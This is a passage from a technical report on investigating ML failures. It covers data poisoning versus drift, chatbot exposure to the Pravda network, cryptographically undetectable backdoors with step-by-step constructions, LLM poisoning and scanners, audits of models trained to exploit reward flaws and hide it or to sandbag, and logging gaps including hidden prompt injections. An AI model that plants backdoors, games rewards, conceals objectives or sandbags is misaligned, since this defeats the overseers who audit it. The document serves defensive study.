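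Reaching 50% in a single week took about 18% more traffic. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% after three weeks, so the slow attack added nearly as much traffic, but no week looked very different from the one before. At growth rates of 5% or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic. At 15%, it rejected much more at first, but after about a month of training on poisoned data, it rejected as little as it did at the slower rates.

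Rubinstein and colleagues ran the slow attack on simulated weeks of traffic because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector didn't work reliably from one week to the next. The simulated traffic had no lasting drift of its own, which should have made poisoning easier to notice, but the attack still succeeded. They also built a detector that uses medians to limit the influence of a minority of extreme values. Poisoning affected this detector far less, but it doesn't show whether anyone caused the damage.

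Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, studied attacks on systems that learn continuously. When the drift detectors they tested reach a warning level, the system starts saving recent cases and trains a replacement model on them. At a higher level, it switches to the replacement. An attacker who fakes drift can therefore cause the system to adopt a model trained on the attacker's data. Fake records that arrive during a real change can also slow the system's adjustment to it.

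The researchers injected two kinds of poison into 12 data streams of one million to ten million cases. In the simpler attack, they randomly mislabelled 5% to 25% of the cases. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial cases that formed a consistent false pattern. With enough false patterns, the classifier did worse than random guessing with any of the five existing detectors.

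Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct normal cases and reduces the influence of those that fit badly. On their robustness score, it averaged 0.82 against wrong labels and 0.75 against false patterns, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best existing detector. Higher is better in their results, but the formula they print defines a loss, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact values. When only 5% to 30% of cases had labels, the scores for false patterns fell to 0.66 for their detector and 0.34 for the best existing one.

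This is good evidence that a system can resist some poisoning while still following real drift, but weaker evidence that anyone can tell poisoning from drift. Korycki and Krawczyk measured how accurate the classifier remained, not how often the detector correctly identified an attack. Their method also relies on poison being a small share of the data and looking different from the rest, and they didn't test it against an attacker who knew this and adapted.

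More recent work has not solved the problem. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning on data from networks of connected devices and found no clear overlap between a drift detector's alarms and the cases with flipped labels. It warns against treating an alarm as proof of poisoning. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the accompanying drift detectors. An attacker may therefore have to defeat two different models at once, which makes an attack harder but not impossible.

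Automatic retraining leaves little time to investigate. In *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models*, a system detected a simulated wave of disguised web addresses within 18 seconds, then took another 27 seconds to retrain on recent data and deploy the new model. That speed is valuable if the recent examples have correct labels, but if an attacker supplied them, the bad model is in service before anybody has read the alert. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* shows a physical version of the same failure. An attacker used a loudspeaker to disturb a vibration sensor, and the detector classified the change as drift and trained a new model of normal behaviour on the disturbed signal.

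On the other side, Warren's theoretical paper *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) defines a poisoning attack mathematically and proves that any attack that works under that definition can be detected. The intuition is that poison has to be related to the clean data in some way to have its intended effect. A bank would still need a way to rule out an honest change with the same effect on its model, and the Boiling Frog results show how hard that can be in practice.

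### Provenance and trusted labels

Evidence from outside the data stream can often help distinguish drift from poisoning. Suppose the bank receives labelled payments from 20 suppliers. A real change in how people shop or steal should usually appear in records from many of them. If one supplier accounts for the whole change, poisoning becomes more likely. If this pattern occurred in 50% of poisoning cases and 5% of ordinary drifts (invented figures), it would multiply the odds of poisoning by ten. A broken export at that supplier would also produce the pattern, so the bank should ask about software changes before it accuses anyone.

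This only works if the bank recorded each example's source when it arrived and the attacker couldn't spread the poison across many sources. The bank can at least use source records to identify whose data to suspend while it investigates, which is much easier than tracing which individual examples did the damage.

Trusted labels provide a more direct test. Suppose the incoming labels show that fraud among small gift-card payments has fallen from 8% to 2%. The bank's analysts pick 400 recent gift-card payments at random and phone the cardholders. They should find about 8 frauds if the fall is real, and about 32 if somebody has been relabelling frauds as honest. Four hundred calls are enough because the analysts already know which kind of payment to check, whereas a general accuracy monitor would have needed thousands of cases.

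The trusted sample has to be recent, because after real concept drift a sample from last year will disagree with the new data just as it would after poisoning. It also has to be out of the attacker's reach, so the bank shouldn't draw it from the same suppliers or let the training program write to it. The test separates real drift from wrong labels, but it doesn't establish intent, because a contractor may have mislabeled the data by mistake.

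The check fails altogether when the poison consists of true records. The junk traffic in the Abilene experiment did cross the network, and the vibration sensor did vibrate. A fraudster who makes small, genuine purchases for months so that an account looks normal also creates accurate, correctly labeled data. Only evidence about who produced the records and why could expose such an attack.

A defender can still limit the harm without identifying its cause. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on how far a poisoning attacker can push one type of detector, including when the attacker controls only part of the traffic. In practice, a defender can limit that control by capping each source's share of the training data. *ExLightNet*, a design for detecting network intrusions, replaces the working model with a retrained one only if the retrained one does better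 on validation data. This is an easy way to protect against general damage. But its designers expect drift to hurt rare classes first, and an average validation score can hide that harm.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The same problem arises with public data. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. A 2025 dispute concerned why chatbots sometimes repeat false claims from these sites. One explanation is that the network floods the web to poison chatbots' training data and search results, a tactic known as grooming. The other is that hardly anyone else has published on some topics, so a chatbot that searches the web finds only poor sources. Researchers call such a gap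 a data void.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argued that the Pravda network was deliberately poisoning chatbots. Their employer NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to UNITED24 Media, all ten repeated some of the claims, and seven cited Pravda articles directly.

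Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 yes-or-no questions. Five came from the NewsGuard report, three were about well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked (such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine), and five were about obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories. They put each question to four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

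| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material tested | 15 false claims | 13 questions |
| Answers supporting a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |
| Citations of Pravda sites | 7 of the 10 chatbots | 8% of answers (34 of 416) |

The two rates aren't directly comparable because the chatbots and questions differed. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. If they are right about the counting, NewsGuard's 33% is too high, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much without the prompts and answers.

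Their main evidence for data voids is which questions produced citations to Pravda. None of the 96 answers to the three well-known questions cited it. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to the obscure ones. They reason that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim.

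That doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker who deliberately filled data voids would leave the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not the Western press has covered the topic, while a campaign aimed at voids should concentrate on obscure subjects. This is a reasonable argument against a carefully targeted campaign, but a weaker one against a crude campaign that publishes everything and succeeds only where it has no competition. The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from 416 answers, because all 96 answers about well-known claims come from just three questions.

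Citation counts may be the wrong measure, because poisoned training data would leave no citation. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet it never cited a Pravda site. It might have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or made a mistake. The absence of links is therefore weak evidence against grooming through training data.

NewsGuard's evidence of intent also has gaps. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." This shows that someone had the idea, but Dougan is known for creating a different network, of fake local news sites. Sadeghi (2024), in *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*, had found that chatbots repeated that network's stories in about a third of answers. The similar rate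 suggests that NewsGuard's 33% for Pravda may largely reflect how chatbots handled such questions in general, rather than the effect of the 3.6 million articles Pravda published in 2024.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources, and that ChatGPT and Gemini had included the network's material in answers. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, so the network's claims could reach a model through it even if nobody was targeting chatbots. These findings make it more plausible that models were exposed to the network's material, but they are compatible with either explanation.

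The data-void account seems better supported for the citations that Alyukov and colleagues observed, though only for a few chatbots in spring 2025. A stronger test would be to ask the same chatbot the same questions with and without Pravda sites in its search results. If removing the sites eliminated the false answers, the sites caused them. To show that the network's operators intended this, an investigator would still need evidence about the operators, such as internal instructions or payments for reaching chatbots.

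## Can a tampered model be recognised by examining it?

If neither the hardware nor the incoming data explains an incident, an investigator can examine the model itself. How much this reveals depends mainly on what the investigator can compare the model with. Comparing the file with a trusted copy will reveal any change within minutes. Someone who can only send questions and read answers can often tell that a service has switched models, but will probably miss a backdoor. An investigator with no basis for comparison has to search for hidden behaviour without knowing what it looks like or whether it exists. For some backdoors, this search is provably infeasible if certain widely accepted assumptions about cryptography are true.

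### Comparing the file with a trusted copy

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit string. Changing one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file with the same hash as a given one. If the bank recorded the hash of its fraud filter on the day it accepted the model, an investigator can recompute the hash and see whether the stored file has changed.

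The recorded hash has to be kept where the attacker couldn't change it, because if an intruder replaced both the model and the hash, the two would still match. A digital signature makes this easier. The publisher computes it from the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released a tool for signing model files in this way.

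A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because an interrupted download or converting the weights to another number format also changes the hash. An investigator who has the trusted copy can compare the two files weight by weight. Damage in transfer would probably affect one stretch of the file, whereas further training would shift weights throughout it.

A valid signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it. If poisoned data planted a backdoor during training, the publisher will have signed the backdoored model, and the signature will be valid. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so an intruder could put it back into service. Even if the file is unchanged, a bit could have been flipped in the copy running in memory.

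Signatures also depend on the mathematics behind them. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected schemes and described the findings as no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. A publisher whose signatures must stay trustworthy for years therefore has good reason to adopt those standards now.

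### Comparing answers through an interface

Customers of a hosted model never see the model file. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked which model a service is running by comparing two samples. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of answers. Drift detectors use the same measure, but here the similarity score compares strings of text.

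With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting the changes that Gao and colleagues tried, such as storing the weights with fewer bits or adding a watermark. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. A provider can cause such a difference by compressing the model to save money, so none of the 11 results is evidence of sabotage.

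*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The study covered three providers and eight model configurations, with questions from four public benchmarks. The test distinguished, for example, what one provider sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini from the official models on both mathematics and science questions. The study also used LLMmap, which identifies a model from characteristic features of its answers, and the two methods broadly agreed.

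The auditor chooses this test's false-alarm rate, so it is one of the few examinations for which that rate is known. The study used 5%, so a single failure among many tests is weak evidence of a difference. Even a real difference may come from a new model version or different settings rather than tampering.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a pass as proof that the provider is serving the genuine model, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sent. Those prompts would almost certainly not include a backdoor's trigger. A dishonest provider could also recognise popular benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

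### A backdoor that no feasible test can find

Without a reference copy, the investigator has to look for a backdoor directly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that finding one can be impossible in practice. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plans to privately sell applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant digits so that the model approves them.

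It can use a digital signature to do this:

1. The company trains an honest model and generates a pair of keys, keeping the private key secret.
2. It treats each application as a message (the name, income and other important details) followed by some digits that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the loan amount.
3. It adds a routine to the model that uses the public key to check whether those digits are a valid signature of the message. If they are, the routine overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the honest answer stands.
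4. For a paying client, the company signs the message with its private key and writes the signature into the spare digits.

An ordinary application has almost no chance of containing a valid signature. Suppose a random guess succeeds one time in 2^128, a common security level. A tester who tried a billion applications a second for a century would have about one chance in 10^20 of triggering the backdoor.

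The bank can't do better by choosing its tests cleverly, either. An input on which the honest and backdoored models disagree must contain a valid signature, so finding such an input without the private key would mean forging a signature. Reading the weights doesn't change this, because the public key only lets the bank check signatures. Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help either, since a signature for one application is useless for another.

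Reading the weights might still reveal that something is wrong. The construction doesn't hide the checking routine, and an inspector might recognise that a loan model has no use for it. But the routine might not look like foreign code, because some signature checks fit into a neural network only four layers deep.

Training the model further may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that standard training leaves its weights unchanged. An attacker can use this method to protect the backdoor. However, a bank that tried to update its model and saw no change in the weights would have an obvious reason to be suspicious.

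### A backdoor that survives inspection of the weights

To fool someone who reads every weight, the attacker needs weights that look just like honest ones. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues achieved this for a simple type of network that uses random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer of units. For each unit i, an honest training program draws a list of random numbers g_i from a bell curve and a random offset b_i, and never changes them. Given an input x, the unit computes

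*cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))*

where g_i · x means multiplying each number in x by the matching number in g_i and adding up the results. Training only decides how much weight each unit gets. The sign of the weighted sum is the answer, for example plus for approval and minus for refusal.

The dishonest company picks a secret list of numbers k. It then draws the g_i from a doctored distribution in which g_i · k is always close to a whole number plus one half. It does not tamper with anything else, including the data and the training of the unit weights. To trigger the backdoor, the company adds k to the input, which moves each cosine half a turn. If the value in the inner brackets was 0.1, the unit's output changes from 0.81 to −0.81. All the other units' outputs change sign too, so the sum also changes sign and a refusal becomes an approval.

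The doctored random numbers lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of k but look like ordinary bell-curve noise in other directions. Finding the right direction among thousands of dimensions is a form of the continuous learning with errors problem (CLWE), for which nobody knows an efficient method. An efficient detector could do barely better than guess whether the backdoor was there, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

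The company only has to tamper with the random number generator. A bank could block this particular attack by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the training program used them, but producing such a proof takes much more computation than training the model.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one uses the same key, k, for every input, so a model that passed every inspection before an attack could provide almost conclusive evidence of tampering afterwards. An investigator who obtains one application in its original and altered forms can subtract one from the other to recover k. In a network without the backdoor, the fractional parts of g_i · k would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance that 100 units would all fall within 0.05 of one half is about 1 in 10^100. This is convincing only if the network has many more units than the input has numbers,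 because otherwise an outsider might have calculated a suitable k after training.

The proof covers a much simpler network than those in common use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this network's untampered weights come from a known random distribution, so a detector has a clear standard for what is normal. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a large pre-trained model.

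*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to deep networks and gives a stronger guarantee. Untampered and backdoored networks have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would not reliably separate them. Other work covers language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. That technique is still too slow for practical use.

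### Whether the assumptions still hold

The signature backdoor requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though almost all cryptography depends on them. Breaking one signature scheme doesn't refute the theorem, because an attacker can use another. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme, and HAWK's designers later withdrew it from NIST's selection process. The theorem is unaffected by this attack and, for the same reason, by the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December.

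The random-feature backdoor needs a more specific assumption, that the continuous learning with errors problem (CLWE) is hard. CLWE is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* (2025) describes a further link to the older learning with errors problem (LWE), which cryptographers have studied intensively for two decades. LWE involves recovering a secret from many equations that each contain a small error.

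*Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026) describes the hardness of LWE for quantum computers as a conjecture, supported by mathematical reductions and the study of known attacks. Two recent claims to have solved LWE or a closely related problem have failed. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE, then withdrew the claim the same month after other researchers found a bug. In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would have had consequences for LWE. Within days, other researchers found a counterexample to one of its steps. Simon hasn't withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez concludes that the latest revision doesn't fix the faulty step.

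A November 2026 result from Anthropic, which nobody has refuted, gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices (lattices with extra algebraic structure). Its running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices. The group considers this meaningful evidence that systems based on those lattices are secure. The proof for the random-feature backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices and doesn't need the extra structure, so the algorithm doesn't undermine its assumption.

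Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also built a version for networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. It relies on the difficulty of finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network of points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of work have produced no efficient method for finding groups much smaller than the square root of the number of points.

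### Backdoors made by ordinary poisoning

Both constructions assume the attacker controls how the model is built. Someone who can only add examples to the training data has much less power, and the theorems don't show that the resulting backdoor would be undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expected poisoning to leave statistical traces that existing methods could find.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what poisoning can hide. If an attacker labels examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and the trained model responds correctly to new triggers, then the training program must have learned the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same program. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, poisoning can't install it.

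Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the rule multiplied every number by a secret factor, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512.

With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the defender's on 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

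This is encouraging for a defender who already has triggered examples, but early in an investigation there may be none. The theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples with PICCOLO, a program that searches a model for possible triggers. When the backdoor required one or two particular strings in the input, this worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. When it required ten strings at once, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The proof also does not cover attackers who use a secret key to tailor the poisoned inputs themselves.

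### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank may not need to know whether its model has a backdoor if it can make any backdoor harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand-washing, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The u cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with different values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had sabotaged the sum of x and y in particular would gain nothing, because the program is almost never given x and y to add.

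The idea can be adapted to models that predict a number when the true relationship is close to linear. To get a safe answer for a suspicious input, the method queries the model at random points on a line through that input, extrapolates from the answers, and takes the median over many such lines. It needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on how many features the input has.

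However, with n features, the basic method guarantees an error below δ only if the original model is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). With 100 features, the model's error must usually be no more than 1/2,000 of the error the bank is willing to accept. The method also has versions for polynomials and for certain yes-or-no functions, including small decision trees. None of these covers a large language model, whose correct answers follow no such simple formula.

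Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had earlier proposed adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

These defences would let a bank keep using a suspect model, but they provide no evidence about whether anyone attacked it. An investigator should save an untouched copy before applying them.

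### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task than judging a model in isolation. The defender receives the model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

The problem can be defined as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an honest model, and then an input is drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker next builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer from the honest one on the trigger and disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

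The defender can train a new model on the suspect model's answers to about 1/(5ε) random inputs. A sample this small will probably miss all the altered inputs, so the new model should behave like an untampered one. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the new models' majority answer to the suspicious input. If that differs from the suspect model's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

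How well this works depends on how flexible the models are, which Christiano and colleagues measure by VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which models of that type can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof limits false alarms to about 1% and missed triggers to about 2%.

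A rarer trigger is harder for an accuracy monitor to detect but easier for this defence to handle, because it can take larger samples without including an altered input. The defence is difficult to apply to large neural networks because they are extremely flexible. For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee would only apply to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion, and the defender would have to train many fresh models on huge samples.

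Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any type of model that an efficient program can learn from examples. For small decision trees and uniformly random inputs, the defence takes little computation. The defender checks whether the input follows an unusually long path through the tree, because singling out a rare exception takes many conditions. For general programs of moderate size, they proved that no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

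The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If attackers could choose it in advance, they could start with a model that already had a strange exception and call the other version honest, and the defender would have no way to tell the two apart. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so these guarantees don't transfer directly to an actual investigation.

### What examiners have found in practice

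An attacker can plant a backdoor with few poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a chosen phrase. If the clean documents in the largest training set averaged 1,000 tokens, about one document in a million was poisoned.

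The researchers planted these backdoors themselves and tested them with the known phrase. Their study shows how easy the attack is, but it did not test whether an examiner would have found the backdoor, and it gives no false-alarm rate. They also tested only a simple trigger with an obvious symptom, so other backdoors may need more documents.

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, tested detection on a large scale. It gave research teams collections of clean and backdoored models to sort. The teams knew that some models had backdoors, and in many rounds about half did. The programme later put more emphasis on mitigating backdoors, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that detecting and removing them is still difficult and requires further research. One complication is that clean models can have "natural" trojans,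 patterns that reliably change their answers although nobody planted them.

A detector's accuracy in such a contest can mislead an investigator. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all models are backdoored, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one in 1,000 is backdoored, it flags about 100 clean models for every backdoored one it catches, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

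*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, presents a scanner for language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner can be used without knowing the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance. It tries to make the model repeat poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and internal attention patterns.

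The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and it found working triggers in most of the six models that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is promising, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The researchers had also planted backdoors of the kind the scanner was designed to find, and its method mainly suits fixed triggers.

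*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have triggered the hidden behaviour. An examiner who didn't know what to look for would have seen an innocent question among hundreds of unrelated texts.

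It may be easier to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple classifier detected when a language model was about to misbehave, using the model's internal activity. The classifier's AUROC was above 99%, meaning it ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. Its false-alarm rate is a separate measure that depends on where the operator sets the threshold. An attacker who knew about the classifier might train the backdoor to evade it.

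For a blind audit in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score its answers during training, and to avoid admitting this (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

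The teams didn't know what they were looking for, but they had good reason to expect a problem because they had been asked to investigate a model built for the exercise. They all examined the same model, so the exercise couldn't measure how often a team would wrongly report a problem in a clean one. The hidden objective also affected many ordinary answers, which probably made it easier to find than a backdoor that only a rare trigger activates.

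*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether one team could identify models that another team had trained to hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. The group also included honest models, and the first team couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart. Briefly training a suspect model on a correct answer restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

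## What do logs and monitoring record, and what do they miss?

Much of the evidence that can help tell an attack from an accident lies outside the model, in login records, supplier files and clean copies of the weights. Investigators can use it only if someone saved it before the incident. Companies mainly log what they need to keep a service running, such as crashes, delays and error messages. In these logs, a wrong answer that arrives on time usually leaves the same kind of entry as a correct one.

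Operators can react faster when a failure produces error messages. When requests to one of Anthropic's models began returning errors on 27 November 2026, the company deployed a fix six minutes after its first public notice, according to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). In August 2025, three bugs made Anthropic's models give worse answers without an error message, and the company took weeks to find them.

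### What each stage leaves behind

Practice varies between companies, but a typical set of records looks something like this:

| Stage | Usually recorded | Often missing | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Where each batch came from and when | A copy of the data exactly as the training program read it | Did someone change an example? |
| Code and settings | Changes to the main program | Settings typed in by hand, versions of outside software | Did the model change, or something around it? |
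| Training | The loss curve, a few checkpoints | Random seeds, the order of examples, the weights between checkpoints | At which step did the damage begin? |
| Serving | The time, length and speed of each request | The full prompt, the exact software and machine | What did the model receive, and what produced the answer? |
| Hardware | Crashes and memory errors | Silent data corruption in arithmetic | Did the chip compute correctly? |

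Data snapshots matter most in a poisoning case. If the bank's pipeline overwrites last month's payment records with corrected ones, nobody can check later whether a correction was legitimate. A team that trains on web pages but saves only their addresses has the same problem, because the pages may have changed since.

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Storing the seed takes almost no space, but without it a second training run will use a different order and end with different weights.

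Intermediate weights take up a lot of storage. One checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes up about a terabyte if it includes the extra numbers the training program needs to resume (roughly 14 bytes per weight in all). Saving every step of a 100,000-step run would fill 100 petabytes. Teams therefore save a checkpoint every few hundred or few thousand steps and delete most of them later. If somebody altered the weights between two checkpoints, an investigator can at best narrow the time down to that interval.

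An assistant's prompt includes its instructions, earlier messages and any retrieved documents as well as the user's question. If the log keeps only the question, it will not contain a prompt injection hidden in one of the documents.

Software settings can be hard to track. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding assistant, Codex. The team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off, and was removing 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow about 10^18 combinations, so unless the log records which ones were on for a given request, investigators can't reconstruct the version of the software that answered it.

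The same investigation shows the value of linking records from different stages. OpenAI changed its feedback tool so engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it. They also tested each type of hardware separately and found slight performance problems on some older machines, which they took out of service.

### Incomplete, deleted, private and altered records

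A busy service may keep the full text of only a sample of requests. Suppose the bank keeps a random 1%, and an attacker uses a backdoor's trigger 20 times. The chance that the log contains at least one of those requests is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The bank could also keep every request that led to a complaint, but that would miss the attacker's requests because the attacker won't complain about them.

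Deletion schedules cause similar losses. In the drift example, the bank could confirm a one-point fall in accuracy only about two months after it began. If the bank deletes requests after 30 days, those from the first month are gone by then.

Even when conversations are logged, privacy rules may stop investigators from reading them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains that internal controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The controls protect users, but they also kept engineers from examining conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Asking users to submit examples is a sensible compromise. OpenAI's engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, but such reports are a biased sample because they cover only failures that somebody noticed.

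An insider may be able to alter the logs. One defence is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the logging machine can still change an entry and recompute the later hashes. To make this detectable, the machine has to send its latest hash regularly to a system that the insider can't write to. A hash stored there at noon will expose any later change to the morning's entries.

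Checking whether a log has been altered won't expose an entry that was false from the start. An insider who controls the training program can make it log one setting and use another. Missing entries are suspicious but not conclusive, since a full disk or a network outage can also leave a gap.

### Why a repeat gives a different answer

An investigator who has the prompt, the weights and the settings can run the model again and compare the answers. Answers often differ between runs even when nothing has been changed, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

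Part of the reason is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random. Operators can switch this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the program choose the most likely token every time. Even then, rounding makes the answer depend on the order in which the chips add numbers, as it can on any two healthy machines:

*(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1*

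In the first sum, 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds a number as large as 10^20.

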